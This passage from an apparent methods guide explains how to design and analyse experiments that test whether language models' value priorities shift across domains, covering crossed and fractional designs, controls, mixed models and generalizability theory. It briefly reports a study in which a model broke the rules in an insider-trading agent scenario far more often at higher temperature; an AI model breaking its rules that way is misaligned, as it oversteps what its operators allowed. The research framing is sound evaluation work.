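The newer experiments collected choices and valuations from the same people, which allowed a more powerful test. That test rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data, assuming that the noise follows a normal distribution. Choices looked more cautious in about half of the groups, and valuations did in the other half. Noise can explain most of the simple comparisons, but that doesn't prove that preferences are stable.

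The equivalent for language models is to ask about every scenario many times in both formats and compare the results within each scenario. In the example above, the two formats would usually favour the same value in each scenario, despite totals of 40% and 62%. If most forced choices about the van driver favour privacy but most free answers about him are scored as favouring the other value, symmetric noise can't explain the difference. A biased scorer still could, so a person should read those answers before anyone concludes that the model's priorities changed.

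## Crossing the factors in one experiment

A crossed experiment presents every scenario in the same wordings, option orders and answer formats, so a researcher can check whether a difference in a model's values between medicine and the workplace appears under all of them.

Four values, such as privacy, safety, honesty and autonomy, form six pairs. For each pair, the researcher writes five skeletons and sets each in four domains, such as medicine, law, finance and the workplace. This turns 30 skeletons into 120 scenarios, and the other factors multiply that number.

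| Factor | Levels | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | 4 | 4 |
| Value pair | 6 | 24 |
| Scenarios for each pair in each domain | 5 | 120 scenarios |
| Question wording | 4 | 480 prompts |
| Format and order: forced choice in two orders, choice with abstention in two orders, one open question | 5 | 2,400 prompts |
| Samples of each prompt | 3 | 7,200 calls per model |

The open question has no options to reorder, so it needs only one version. The wordings have to suit all three formats. "What should the doctor do?" works with or without a list of options, but "Should the doctor keep the secret?" would give away one of the options in the open format. The design produces 1,440 free answers, which take at least 1,440 more calls to score with another model.

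Each new factor multiplies the number of calls. If the model advises the doctor in one framing and makes the decision itself in another, the total doubles to 14,400.

Published experiments can be much larger. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) collected 972,000 answers from nine models to test whether a hint, such as a claim that experts favour option A, changes their answers to factual and moral questions. Its five factors have 72 combinations, but each question is either factual or moral, so it appears in only 36 of them. The questions are therefore nested in domain, as the finished scenarios are here.

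### What to cross and what to sample

Value pair, option order, response format and framing have only a few levels, and the researcher chooses each level deliberately. Every level should appear in every domain, because a factor's effect may differ between domains.

A second experiment by Trhlik and colleagues shows how large such differences can be. They asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes, such as receiving money or saving animals, as part of different writing tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rank of a money outcome changed significantly in 51% of comparisons between two tasks, while the rank of an outcome about the AI's own survival or values changed in only 12%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 4% for money and 35% for the AI's survival or values. Testing only money outcomes would therefore have made Llama look stable and Claude unstable, while outcomes about the AI would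 have suggested the opposite.

Skeletons and question wordings are different because the researcher picks a few from many possibilities. Different skeletons can get different wordings, provided that all four domain versions of a skeleton get the same ones. For example, the researcher could write 20 wordings and give each skeleton four of them. Each wording would then appear with six skeletons, and the total would stay at 7,200 calls. The results would no longer depend on just four wordings, but it would be harder to tell a wording's general effect from its effect on particular skeletons.

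Taking fewer repeated samples is usually the best way to save calls. When Chandak and colleagues asked 12 models about each clinical dilemma ten times, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. If a study takes one sample of each prompt instead of three, the same 7,200 calls cover 15 skeletons per value pair instead of five.

A pilot may also show that one format is unnecessary. When Chandak and colleagues stopped instructing models to choose, about 99% of answers still recommended one of the two options. The models that Mahajan and colleagues tested abstained far more often, but their prompts included "equal" and "depends" as explicit options. If forced choice and choice with abstention give almost the same results in every domain, dropping one of them saves 2,880 calls.

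### Running only part of the design

A fractional factorial design uses a balanced selection of the possible combinations. Suppose an experiment has two domains, two framings and two option orders, which make eight combinations. The researcher runs only the four in this table, which gives invented win rates for privacy.

| Domain | Framing | Private option printed | Privacy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
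| Medicine | Model advises | First | 70% |
| Medicine | Model decides | Second | 70% |
| Workplace | Model advises | Second | 50% |
| Workplace | Model decides | First | 50% |

The four combinations tested can't show whether the domain matters, even though each domain has both framings and both orders. Privacy seems 20 points stronger in medicine, but the same numbers would appear if the domain made no difference and the model leaned towards the first option when advising and the second when deciding. In that case, the four missing combinations would show privacy at 50% in medicine and 70% at work, and all eight together would give 60% in both.

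This problem is called aliasing. Chen (2026), in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*, gives the general formula. If $\tau_D$ is the domain effect and $\tau_{FO}$ is the interaction between framing and order, the two halves of this design estimate

$$\tau_D + \tau_{FO} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tau_D - \tau_{FO}$$

In the example, $\tau_D$ is 0 and $\tau_{FO}$ is 20 points, so one half shows a gap of 20 points and the other a gap of −20. Researchers usually justify running only a fraction of the combinations by assuming that interactions like $\tau_{FO}$ are negligible. That is risky for language models, since Huang found position effects that reversed when only the answer labels changed.

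Some fractions alias less than others. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) describes "Resolution V" designs, which keep single effects and two-way interactions separate from one another. These designs help because a domain effect is a two-way interaction between domain and value pair. But a claim about domains also needs evidence that this effect doesn't depend on the framing, and such a dependence would be a three-way interaction. With five two-level factors and 16 of the 32 combinations, the standard Resolution V design cannot separate that three-way interaction from the interaction between the two remaining factors, such as option order and wording.

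The larger design can include framing and stay at 7,200 calls instead of doubling. In 15 of the 30 skeletons, wordings 1 and 2 would ask for advice, and wordings 3 and 4 would ask the model to decide. The other 15 would reverse this. Each skeleton would keep the same arrangement in all four domains. But the researcher could no longer tell whether framing matters more under some wordings than others, because such a difference would look like a difference between the two groups of skeletons.

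Running only some of the combinations takes fewer calls, but it does not reduce the error for a given number of calls. Chen considers experiments that assign each participant to one combination. With the same total number of participants, running half the combinations puts twice as many participants in each, but each combination also counts twice as much towards the estimate. On average these changes cancel, so the estimated error is no smaller than in a full design.

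For language models, it is therefore usually better to keep every combination and take fewer samples. With one sample of each prompt, the full design with both framings needs only 4,800 calls. Testing a fraction of the combinations makes more sense when each one takes a lot of compute. For example, *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tests five changes to the design of small language models. Each combination requires training a new model, so it covers only 16 of the 32 combinations, with two training runs each.

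### Three scenarios and 10,500 calls

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) is the nearest published example of a crossed design. It tested nine models as AI agents in three simulated workplaces. One agent monitors an industrial site and can stop a chemical leak, but has instructions to wait for legal review. Another can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. The third, at a financial company, can tell a user what the privacy policy says or just link to it.

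Each scenario has five complete paraphrases, five levels of escalation, such as a leak that threatens more and more people and wildlife, and three dominance conditions. In one condition, both actions are defensible. In the other two, added facts, such as a manager's approval of the intervention, make one action clearly right or clearly wrong. Libert and colleagues crossed all three factors and sampled each of the 25 ambiguous combinations 100 times and each of the 50 clear ones 20 times, for a total of 3,500 calls per scenario and 10,500 per model.

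Their stability measure asks how much the rate of choosing an action varies between paraphrases when the stakes stay the same. Let $s_j^2$ be the variance of the five paraphrases' rates at escalation level $j$, and $\bar p_j$ their average. Then

$$S = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\frac{\max\left(0,\; s_j^2 - \bar p_j(1-\bar p_j)/100\right)}{0.30}}$$

The subtracted term is the variance that 100 random samples would produce even if the paraphrases had no effect. Five rates can have a variance of at most 0.30, so $S$ runs from 0 to 1. If the paraphrases gave rates of 60%, 70%, 70%, 70% and 80% at every level, $S$ would be 0.90. With rates of 10%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 90%, it would be 0.28.

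Paraphrasing sometimes reversed a model's behaviour. At one escalation level in one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate differed by 99 percentage points between two paraphrases. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one case, and the largest gap for the ninth, Mistral Large, was 46 points.

These figures are worst cases, since each model's figure is the largest gap among 15 combinations of scenario and level, and each gap compares the two most extreme of five paraphrases. The rewrites also changed a lot of text at once. In a separate test with an insider-trading scenario, changing the wording and sentence structure had much larger effects than changing the name of the AI system or its manager.

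Other studies found much smaller effects on average. When Chandak and colleagues paraphrased the value-laden sentences in their clinical cases, fewer than 9% of decisions changed, even when they replaced every word in those sentences. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios, and each model reached the same verdict on both versions of at least nine pairs. Even with a low average, paraphrasing could completely reverse the verdict in a few scenarios, so a single paraphrase could decide the result for a domain that contains only one scenario.

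Libert and colleagues combined stability with three other scores. Monotonicity is high if the rate doesn't move back and forth as the stakes rise. Decisiveness is high if the rate stays away from 50%. The last score is high if the model picks the right action when the facts make clear which action is right. They call the geometric mean of the four scores a model's "moral competence" in a scenario. The scores of five of the nine models show how much this varied.

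| Model | Chemical leak | Financial company | Elderly customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

A model's score in one scenario did not predict its score in another. The rank correlation between the chemical leak and the financial company is about −0.6, and the other two correlations are about 0.2 and −0.2. With only nine models, all three could differ from zero by chance. Many of the low scores in the financial company scenario reflect indecision, since six models scored below 0.20 on decisiveness there. A model can score low on decisiveness because it gives both sides of the dilemma equal weight.

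Each domain in the table has only one scenario, so the scores can't separate the effect of the domain from the effect of the scenario. The scenarios also differ in what the agent's instructions say, who might suffer and what counts as acting. For example, the agent has to break an instruction to stop the leak, but may be following one when it recommends the expensive plan. The table therefore doesn't show that Gemini is competent in environmental work but not in finance, since it might have scored 0.9 on a second financial scenario.

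Libert and colleagues used three scenarios, which they acknowledge is a small sample, and they do not claim a domain effect. More calls on the same scenarios would not help show one, just as a thousand runs of the driver scenario would not. The 7,200-call design uses fewer calls but spreads them over 120 scenarios.

### What to hold fixed and what to record

The model version, system prompt, access route, reasoning setting and temperature should be the same in every domain, and the study should report them all. If a researcher runs the medical prompts on Monday and the workplace prompts on Friday, an unannounced model update in between could look like a domain effect. Shuffling all the prompts into one random order prevents this.

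Reasoning settings are hard to match between models. Madur tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, first with reasoning off or minimal and then with light reasoning. The majority verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash and in 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of these changes are probably noise, because verdicts also varied between identical calls in up to 7% of scenarios. Average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens (short pieces of text) for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen, so Claude's verdicts may have been stable because it reasoned so little.

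Researchers cannot always fix the amount of reasoning. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.1 automatically adjusts when and how much it reasons, and a request to turn reasoning off returns an error. Such a model might reason at greater length about patients than about employees. Researchers should therefore record the number of reasoning tokens for each call and compare the averages between domains.

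Temperature controls how much chance affects each word a model picks, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. Researchers often set it to zero to make results repeatable, but this does not remove wording effects, because wording changes the probabilities themselves. Suppose a model that answers with a single letter has a 55% probability of choosing privacy under one wording and 45% under another. At a temperature of 1, the win rates differ by ten points. At zero, the model always chooses privacy under the first wording and never under the second, a difference of 100 points. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 models at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, and rewording still changed their scores.

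Even at temperature zero, a model can give different answers to identical prompts. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini's text differed about a quarter of the time, although different text need not mean a different decision. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to server load. Servers process requests in batches, which are larger when the server is busy. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. These tiny rounding differences can change which word the model chooses when two are almost equally likely.

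Temperature can also change how often a model takes an action. In the insider-trading scenario, Libert and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature zero and 53.3% at 0.6. Researchers should check that the setting took effect. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the temperature setting without reporting an error.

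Finally, the study should count refusals and invalid answers separately for each combination of domain, value pair and format. Sauter and Schirmer report these counts for each model across all questions, which could hide a concentration in one domain. In Madur's study, 1.2% of calls failed or gave answers that the software couldn't read. At that rate, the 7,200-call design would lose about 86 answers. If they were all about privacy and safety in medicine, that cell would lose 29% of its 300 answers.

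### Controls

Even a real difference between the doctor's and the manager's answers should be compared with how much a model's answers change for other reasons. Three controls measure that change, and Chandak and colleagues used a version of each on three models.

| Control | Example with the van driver | Decisions that changed in the clinical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Identical repeat | Send the same prompt again | 3% |
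| Meaningless change | Change the driver's name or reword a sentence | Under 9%, after rewording |
| Change that ought to matter | Make another blackout much more or less likely | 23%, after reversing the value-laden content |

Including a meaningless change, such as a paraphrase, matters because every comparison between domains also changes some of the text. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem using 919 medical exam questions. Changing the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the model's answers, but paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrase for comparison, the first figure would look like evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

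They then repeated an earlier analysis of how gender and writing style affect medical decisions, but compared each effect with that of a paraphrase. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. But the same comparison still showed a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

Yang and colleagues matched the amount of text that changed, because larger edits tend to change more answers. If turning the doctor's scenario into the manager's replaces 15% of the words, the meaningless change should replace about 15% as well. They also tried adding an irrelevant sentence to the start of each prompt, which is simpler but doesn't match the size of the edit.

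The direction in which answers change matters as much as how many change. Suppose moving 100 scenarios from the workplace to medicine changes 14 answers, all from safety to privacy, and a meaningless edit also changes 14, with seven going each way. Both edits change 14% of answers, but only the change of domain affects privacy's win rate, raising it by 14 points.

A change that ought to affect the answers can expose a position lock and show whether the experiment could detect a domain effect at all. If the answers don't change, finding no difference between domains means little. Libert and colleagues' study made such a change with its escalation levels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the expensive plan to the elderly customer 96% of the time when it cost slightly more and 2% when it cost half her monthly pension. The study's monotonicity score would not reveal a model whose answers don't depend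 on the stakes, because a rate that never changes gets the maximum score. Researchers should look directly at how much the answers change.

Every domain should include all three controls, but not in every wording and format. The three samples of each prompt already provide identical repeats. Testing a meaningless change to all 120 scenarios takes 720 calls, using one wording, forced choice in both orders and three samples. Versions with higher and lower stakes take another 1,440, bringing the experiment's total to 9,360 calls per model.

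## Estimating the domain effect and its uncertainty

The crossed design produces 7,200 answers per language model, but they come from only 30 skeletons and a handful of wordings. A mixed model accounts for this by giving each source of variation its own term.

### One equation for all the answers

The researcher first names one value of each pair as the first, such as privacy in privacy against safety. Let $p$ be the probability that the language model chooses the first-named value. A mixed-effects logistic model is then

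$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu + V_v + D_d + (VD)_{vd} + S_s + Q_q + (QD)_{qd} + (b + B_d)\,o + F_f + (FD)_{fd}$$

Here $o$ is 1 if the prompt lists the first-named value first, −1 if it lists that value second, and 0 for an open question.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mu$ | The overall lean towards the first-named values |
| $V_v$ | How much the lean for value pair $v$ differs from the overall lean |
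| $D_d$ | A shift in domain $d$ that is the same for every value pair |
| $(VD)_{vd}$ | A further shift in domain $d$ that is peculiar to value pair $v$ |
| $S_s$ | Whatever is peculiar to scenario $s$ |
| $Q_q$ and $(QD)_{qd}$ | The push from question wording $q$ in every domain, and its extra push in domain $d$ |
| $b$ and $B_d$ | The pull of the first printed option in every domain, and its extra pull in domain $d$ |
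| $F_f$ and $(FD)_{fd}$ | The effect of response format $f$ in every domain, and its extra effect in domain $d$ |

The domain effect is $(VD)_{vd}$. The term $D_d$ captures any shift that moves every pair towards its first-named value. Such a shift is hard to interpret as a priority because the choice of first-named value is arbitrary. That choice also affects how a shift divides between the two terms, so the researcher should make it before seeing the data. With a single value pair, the equation can't separate the two terms, and a contrast between domains includes both.

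When researchers average win rates, a stronger position bias in one domain can look like a weaker preference there. The order terms prevent this. A fuller equation would also let wording, order and format affect each value pair differently. The most useful addition is an interaction between value pair, domain and format. If it is large, the domain effect under forced choice differs from the one in free text, and a single number can't describe both. Abstentions don't fit an equation with two outcomes, so they need a second equation that predicts whether the language model abstains.

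Value pair, domain, order and format are fixed effects. Scenarios and wordings are random effects, so the model treats them as samples and estimates one variance component for scenarios and another for wordings. Sauter and Schirmer specified a logistic model of this kind for their human survey, with random effects for participants and scenarios. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) uses a linear version for language models' moral choices, with random effects for scenarios and for the irrelevant material added to them.

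### Separating an interaction from a general bias

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had a similar problem when they compared language models. A model that rates the word "hospital" as unpleasant may have an unusual reaction to hospitals, or it may give low ratings to everything. They asked ten open models to rate 107,083 words on 14 scales, such as pleasantness, concreteness and morality, five times each. For each scale they fitted

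$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}$$

where $\tau_i$ is the models' shared view of word $i$, $\beta_j$ is model $j$'s general tendency to rate high or low, and $\iota_{ij}$ is model $j$'s particular reaction to word $i$. The last term is variation between repeats. If a model rates every word a point lower than the others do, $\beta_j$ absorbs the difference. If it does so only for "hospital", the difference goes into $\iota_{ij}$.

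The same equation applies to domains if we replace words with value pairs and models with domains. Then $\beta_j$ corresponds to $D_d$ and $\iota_{ij}$ to the domain effect.

On average, the interaction accounted for 16.9% of the variation in ratings, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for association with gender. Morality had an unusually large general bias, so a comparison of models' average moral ratings would partly reflect how high or low each model tends to rate.

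The five repeats were essential because with one rating per word and model, nobody could tell the interaction from noise. But 107,083 words, ten models and five repeats account for all of the roughly 5.4 million ratings per scale, so each scale must have used only one wording. Some of the 16.9% could therefore come from how models react to a word in that particular prompt. A study of domains that used only one wording would have the same weakness.

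### The term that researchers most easily leave out

In matched scenarios, each skeleton belongs to one value pair but appears in every domain, so $S_s$ must be split into a part shared by all versions of the skeleton and a part specific to each version. The second part is called a random slope because it lets the effect of domain vary between skeletons. For example, the van driver's story might gain 30 points for privacy in medicine while the story about the infected cook gains nothing.

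Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated what happens without this term. Each simulated experiment had 24 units, each of which belonged to one of two groups and appeared in two conditions. The units correspond to skeletons here, the groups to value pairs, and the conditions to domains. There was no true interaction, so a sound test should have falsely detected one in about 5% of experiments.

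| Repeats per unit in each condition | False positives without the slope | False positives with the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 6% |
| 8 | 27% | 6% |
| 16 | 40% | 6% |

Extra repeats made the faulty analysis worse because they shrank the only error it included. Barr's outcomes were continuous rather than two-way choices, but the same problem arises in a logistic model. Question wordings need an even larger term because each wording is used with every value pair in every domain, so its effect may differ between combinations of value pair and domain.

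*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) shows how common such overconfidence can be in a mature field. Brain-imaging studies often compare responses to two kinds of picture or word without allowing for variation within each kind. When Westfall and colleagues reanalysed existing data with that variation included, they found that the usual methods had inflated most test statistics by 50% to 200%. In their simulations, the inflation was worst with many participants and few stimuli, which resembles a values study with thousands of model calls on a few scenarios.

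### What the estimate should generalise to

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out generalizability theory in a 1972 book. Researchers use it to estimate how far a result obtained under one set of conditions would hold under others they consider equally acceptable. All the acceptable conditions together are called the universe, and the average result over them is the universe score. For a domain study, the universe might contain every realistic conflict between privacy and safety in medicine and every fair wording of the question.

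Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, explain that the researcher chooses the universe, the set of conditions that may vary, based on how people will use the scores. An analysis that then leaves out one of those conditions will underestimate the error. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, applies a similar distinction to tests of ability. It separates a language model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

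In generalizability theory, a generalizability study (G-study) estimates the variance component of each facet and interaction. A decision study (D-study) then uses those components to predict how precise a different design would be.

### A worked example

Suppose a study compares medicine with the workplace for one value pair. It has five scenarios per domain, each written independently, and asks about all of them in the same four wordings, with six repeats. The G-study gives these variances on the log-odds scale:

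| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | 0.60 |
| Wording, the same in both domains | 0.20 |
| Wording by domain | 0.10 |
| Residual, for a single answer | 1.0 |

The wording effect of 0.20 cancels when the researcher subtracts one domain from the other, because both domains use the same wordings. The squared standard error of the difference is therefore

$$SE^2 = 2\left(\frac{0.60}{5} + \frac{0.10}{4} + \frac{1.0}{5 \times 4 \times 6}\right) = 0.307$$

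The factor of 2 is there because both domains contribute error. The standard error is 0.55, or 0.13 if the researcher counts only the residual.

Suppose the estimated difference is 0.8, which would raise a win rate from 50% to 69%. Dividing it by the standard error gives a z-value, and researchers usually call a result significant if z is above about 2. How convincing this result looks depends on what it claims to cover:

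| Claim about privacy in medicine and at work | Sources of error | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| These scenarios, in these wordings | Residual | 0.13 | 6.2 |
| These scenarios, in any similar wording | Residual, wording by domain | 0.26 | 3.1 |
| Any similar scenarios, in any similar wording | Residual, wording by domain, scenarios | 0.55 | 1.4 |

Only the last row supports a statement about medicine and the workplace. Its 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to 1.9. If privacy's win rate at work is 50%, the rate in medicine could be anywhere from 43% to 87%.

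The D-study formula shows what the researcher could do about this.

| Design | Calls | Standard error | z for a difference of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 240 | 0.55 | 1.4 |
| Four separate wordings for each domain | 240 | 0.64 | 1.3 |
| 24 repeats instead of 6 | 960 | 0.54 | 1.5 |
| 20 scenarios per domain instead of 5 | 960 | 0.34 | 2.4 |

Using separate wordings for each domain increases the error because the wording variance of 0.20 no longer cancels. Using 720 extra calls for repeats helps very little, but using them for new scenarios makes the difference between domains statistically significant.

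Matching the scenarios would also help. If 0.40 of the scenario variance comes from the skeletons and both domains share them, that part cancels too. With five skeletons, the standard error falls to 0.38 and z rises to 2.1. This still isn't enough, because five skeletons give only a rough estimate of the variance, so a t-test on the five differences requires a value of about 2.8.

The example is optimistic, partly because its residual variance of 1.0 is low for a choice between two options. On the log-odds scale, a single answer has a variance of about 4 when the win rate is near 50%, and more as the win rate approaches 0% or 100%. With a residual variance of 4, the z-values fall from 6.2 and 1.4 to 3.1 and 1.3.

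The example also has only one value pair, so it can't separate a domain effect from a general shift. Adding a second pair with the same variances and subtracting its domain difference from the first pair's would raise the standard error to between 0.72 and 0.78, depending on whether the wording-by-domain effects are the same for both pairs. If the two domain differences were 0.8 apart, the z-value would be about 1.

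### Deciding where to spend calls

Researchers don't know these variances before they start, but a small pilot can estimate them. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, developed this approach for evaluations in which one language model often judges the answers of another. The score of one answer is

$$Y = \mu + \alpha_i + \phi_v + \tau_h + \lambda_m + \text{two-way interactions} + \epsilon + \rho$$

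The first four terms after $\mu$ are the effects of item $i$, prompt wording $v$, temperature $h$, and judge or tested model $m$. The last two are the effects of more complicated interactions and the noise between repeats. Items and wordings are random effects, while temperature and model are fixed. The D-study divides each variance by the number of levels the new design would average over. For an interaction between item and judge, that is the number of items times the number of judges.

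Messing applied the equation to a safety test in which three judges assessed 141 answers from four language models. These are the main contributions to the variance of the average score:

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Item, within a category of hazard | 20.8% |
| Item by judge | 16.7% |
| Wording by judge | 12.4% |
| Wording | Under 0.5% |

The small share for wording refers to the instructions given to the judges, so it doesn't show that the wording of a question has little effect on the language model under test. Wording also affected the judges more than this share suggests. The 12.4% means that rewording the instructions affected some judges differently from others, and these effects largely cancelled in the average. The large judge share is a strong reason to use several scorers in every domain of a values study with open-ended answers.

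Using three judges and three wordings without repeats reduced the standard error of the safety score by 49%, but required nine times as many judgments as one judge and one wording. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats reduced it by only another 5% and required 120 times as many judgments as one judge and one wording.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test scored without a judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the three wording terms for 2.7%. After a pilot with 30 questions, the best design according to the D-study was therefore to add questions until all 170 remaining ones were used, and only then add wordings. With large budgets, this design roughly halved the error compared with asking every question in one wording. Asking each question three times in the same wording produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those of the recommended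 design.

The 2.7% depends on which wordings count as acceptable. Messing excluded a fifth wording that led to many cut-off answers because it did not ask for a letter. Scoring those answers as wrong would have raised the wording share to 70%. Messing counts a wording as acceptable only if it keeps the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring.

In Messing's safety and political applications, standard errors that ignored these sources of variation were 53% to 70% too small. In the worked example, the standard error based only on residual variation is 77% too small. More data can make the problem worse, because the intervals narrow around a value specific to one judge and one wording. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the usual 95% intervals from one judge and one wording contained the target value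 only 78% of the time once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons.

Messing's formula predicts the error of an overall average, so a domain study needs a version for the difference between domains and a pilot that includes at least two domains. In the worked example, doubling the number of scenarios would lower the standard error from 0.55 to 0.42. Doubling the number of wordings would lower it only to 0.52, and doubling the number of repeats would barely change it.

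The variances estimated from a pilot are uncertain. In Kishore's simulated study, the estimated variance for prompts was 0.053, but its 95% interval ran from 0.016 to 0.996 because there were only four prompts. Kishore recommends six to ten prompts. Finding no wording-by-domain variance in a pilot with four wordings is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Generalizability theory also can't detect an error that all the conditions share. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into every simulated judge, and the reliability figures did not reflect it. Likewise, if every medical scenario describes a milder danger than its workplace counterpart, the analysis will count any resulting difference in the model's answers as a domain effect.

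### Measurement invariance across domains

This is the statistical side of measurement invariance. *Position* writes an answer as a starting level plus a multiple of the underlying trait. With a separate equation for each domain, this becomes

$$X_d = \alpha_d + \lambda_d\,\xi_d + \varepsilon$$

where $\xi_d$ is the language model's priority in domain $d$, $\alpha_d$ is the starting level and $\lambda_d$ is how strongly the answers respond to the priority. Comparing priorities across domains requires the same $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ in each. If medical items favour privacy because their wording makes the danger sound remote, $\alpha$ is higher in medicine. If the language model often answers medical questions with a standard disclaimer whatever it prioritises, $\lambda$ is lower there. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a prompt meant to measure uncertainty in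 one language model measures the refusal policy of another.

A higher $\alpha$ and a stronger priority for privacy can produce the same answers, so telling them apart requires evidence beyond the answers themselves, such as independent ratings of the stakes.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to require invariance. *GYROval* uses an index of human values whose creator, Christian Welzel, rejects strict invariance as a condition for comparing cultures. Another analysis found that most of this index fails that condition even among people in different countries. A domain study can depend less on invariance by making a weaker claim, such as that privacy ranks above safety in both domains, rather than that privacy's lead is 0.8 log-odds larger in one of them.

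### What partial pooling does to small differences

A study of many domains will probably find some large differences by chance. Partial pooling reduces this problem by pulling each domain's estimate towards the average of all domains, and it pulls noisy estimates hardest. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives the formula

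$$\hat{\mu}_a = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_a^2}\,(Z_a - \mu)$$

where $Z_a$ is the raw estimate for group $a$, $\sigma_a^2$ is its error variance, $\mu$ is the overall average and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true group values.

In the worked example, each domain's estimate has an error variance of 0.153. If the true domain values have a standard deviation of 0.3, $\tau^2$ is 0.09 and pooling keeps a fraction 0.37 of each domain's estimated deviation from the average. If medicine is estimated at 0.4 above the average and the workplace at 0.4 below it, pooling shrinks the difference between them from 0.8 to 0.30. With 20 scenarios per domain, the estimates are more precise and the pooled difference is 0.49.

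*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) proves that pooled estimates have a smaller average squared error than the raw ones. In the example, the average squared error falls from 0.153 to 0.057. But this is an average over domains, and pooling can hide a domain that really is exceptional.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends partial pooling for AI evaluations and warns that separate analyses of each domain lead to overstated claims about differences between domains. In its example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. With so much data, pooling left this large difference almost unchanged.

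Their settings could be a poor choice for a small study of values. They assume, before seeing any data, that domains differ by only about 0.1 log-odds. If the researcher fixed the spread at 0.1 in the worked example, pooling would shrink the difference from 0.8 to 0.05. With only two or four domains, the data provide little information about the true spread, so this assumption can largely determine the result. Researchers should show the domain effect under several plausible assumptions about the spread.

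Luettgau and colleagues also treat two results as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This can happen simply because one domain has few scenarios and therefore a wide interval. It is safer to choose a margin in advance, such as ±0.2 log-odds, and to call two domains equivalent only if the whole interval for their difference falls within it.

### Checking the estimate

Shuffling the domain labels shows how large a difference can arise by chance. With matched scenarios, the researcher swaps the labels "medicine" and "workplace" for a random selection of skeletons, estimates the difference again, and repeats this many times. If the real labels give a larger difference than 95% of the shuffles, the difference is unlikely to be due to the choice of skeletons alone.

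All answers to a scenario must move together when the labels are shuffled. Shuffling individual answers would treat them as independent, which was the mistake behind the z-value of 6.2. Five skeletons allow only 32 arrangements of the labels. Even if all five favour privacy more in medicine, two of the 32 arrangements give a difference at least that large in either direction. The p-value is then 6.25%, so a two-sided test with five skeletons cannot reach the usual 5% limit. With six skeletons, the lowest possible p-value is 3.1%.

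Kriegmair and Wulff ran a similar check by simulating 100 datasets per scale with no interaction between language model and word, then fitting their equation to each. The interaction accounted for less than 0.033% of the variance in the simulated data, compared with 4.8% to 34.0% in the real data. For a domain study, the simulated data should keep the variation between scenarios and wordings and remove only the domain effect. Neither this check nor the previous one detects unequal stakes across domains.

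To test whether the domain effect helps predict new answers, the researcher fits the equation with and without the $(VD)_{vd}$ term to some of the skeletons and compares how well each version predicts the answers for the rest. The fitting data must exclude every wording, order and repeat of the held-out skeletons. Otherwise, the equation is tested on prompts nearly identical to those it was fitted to. Holding out whole wordings tests whether the effect also holds for new wordings.

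Kriegmair and Wulff ran a related test across scales, predicting each language model's unusual reactions to words on one scale from its reactions on the other 13. For all ten models, the model's own reactions were better predictors than other models' reactions. A domain effect could be tested in a similar way. If privacy gains weight in medicine under forced choice, the skeletons that show this gain should tend to show it in free text too.

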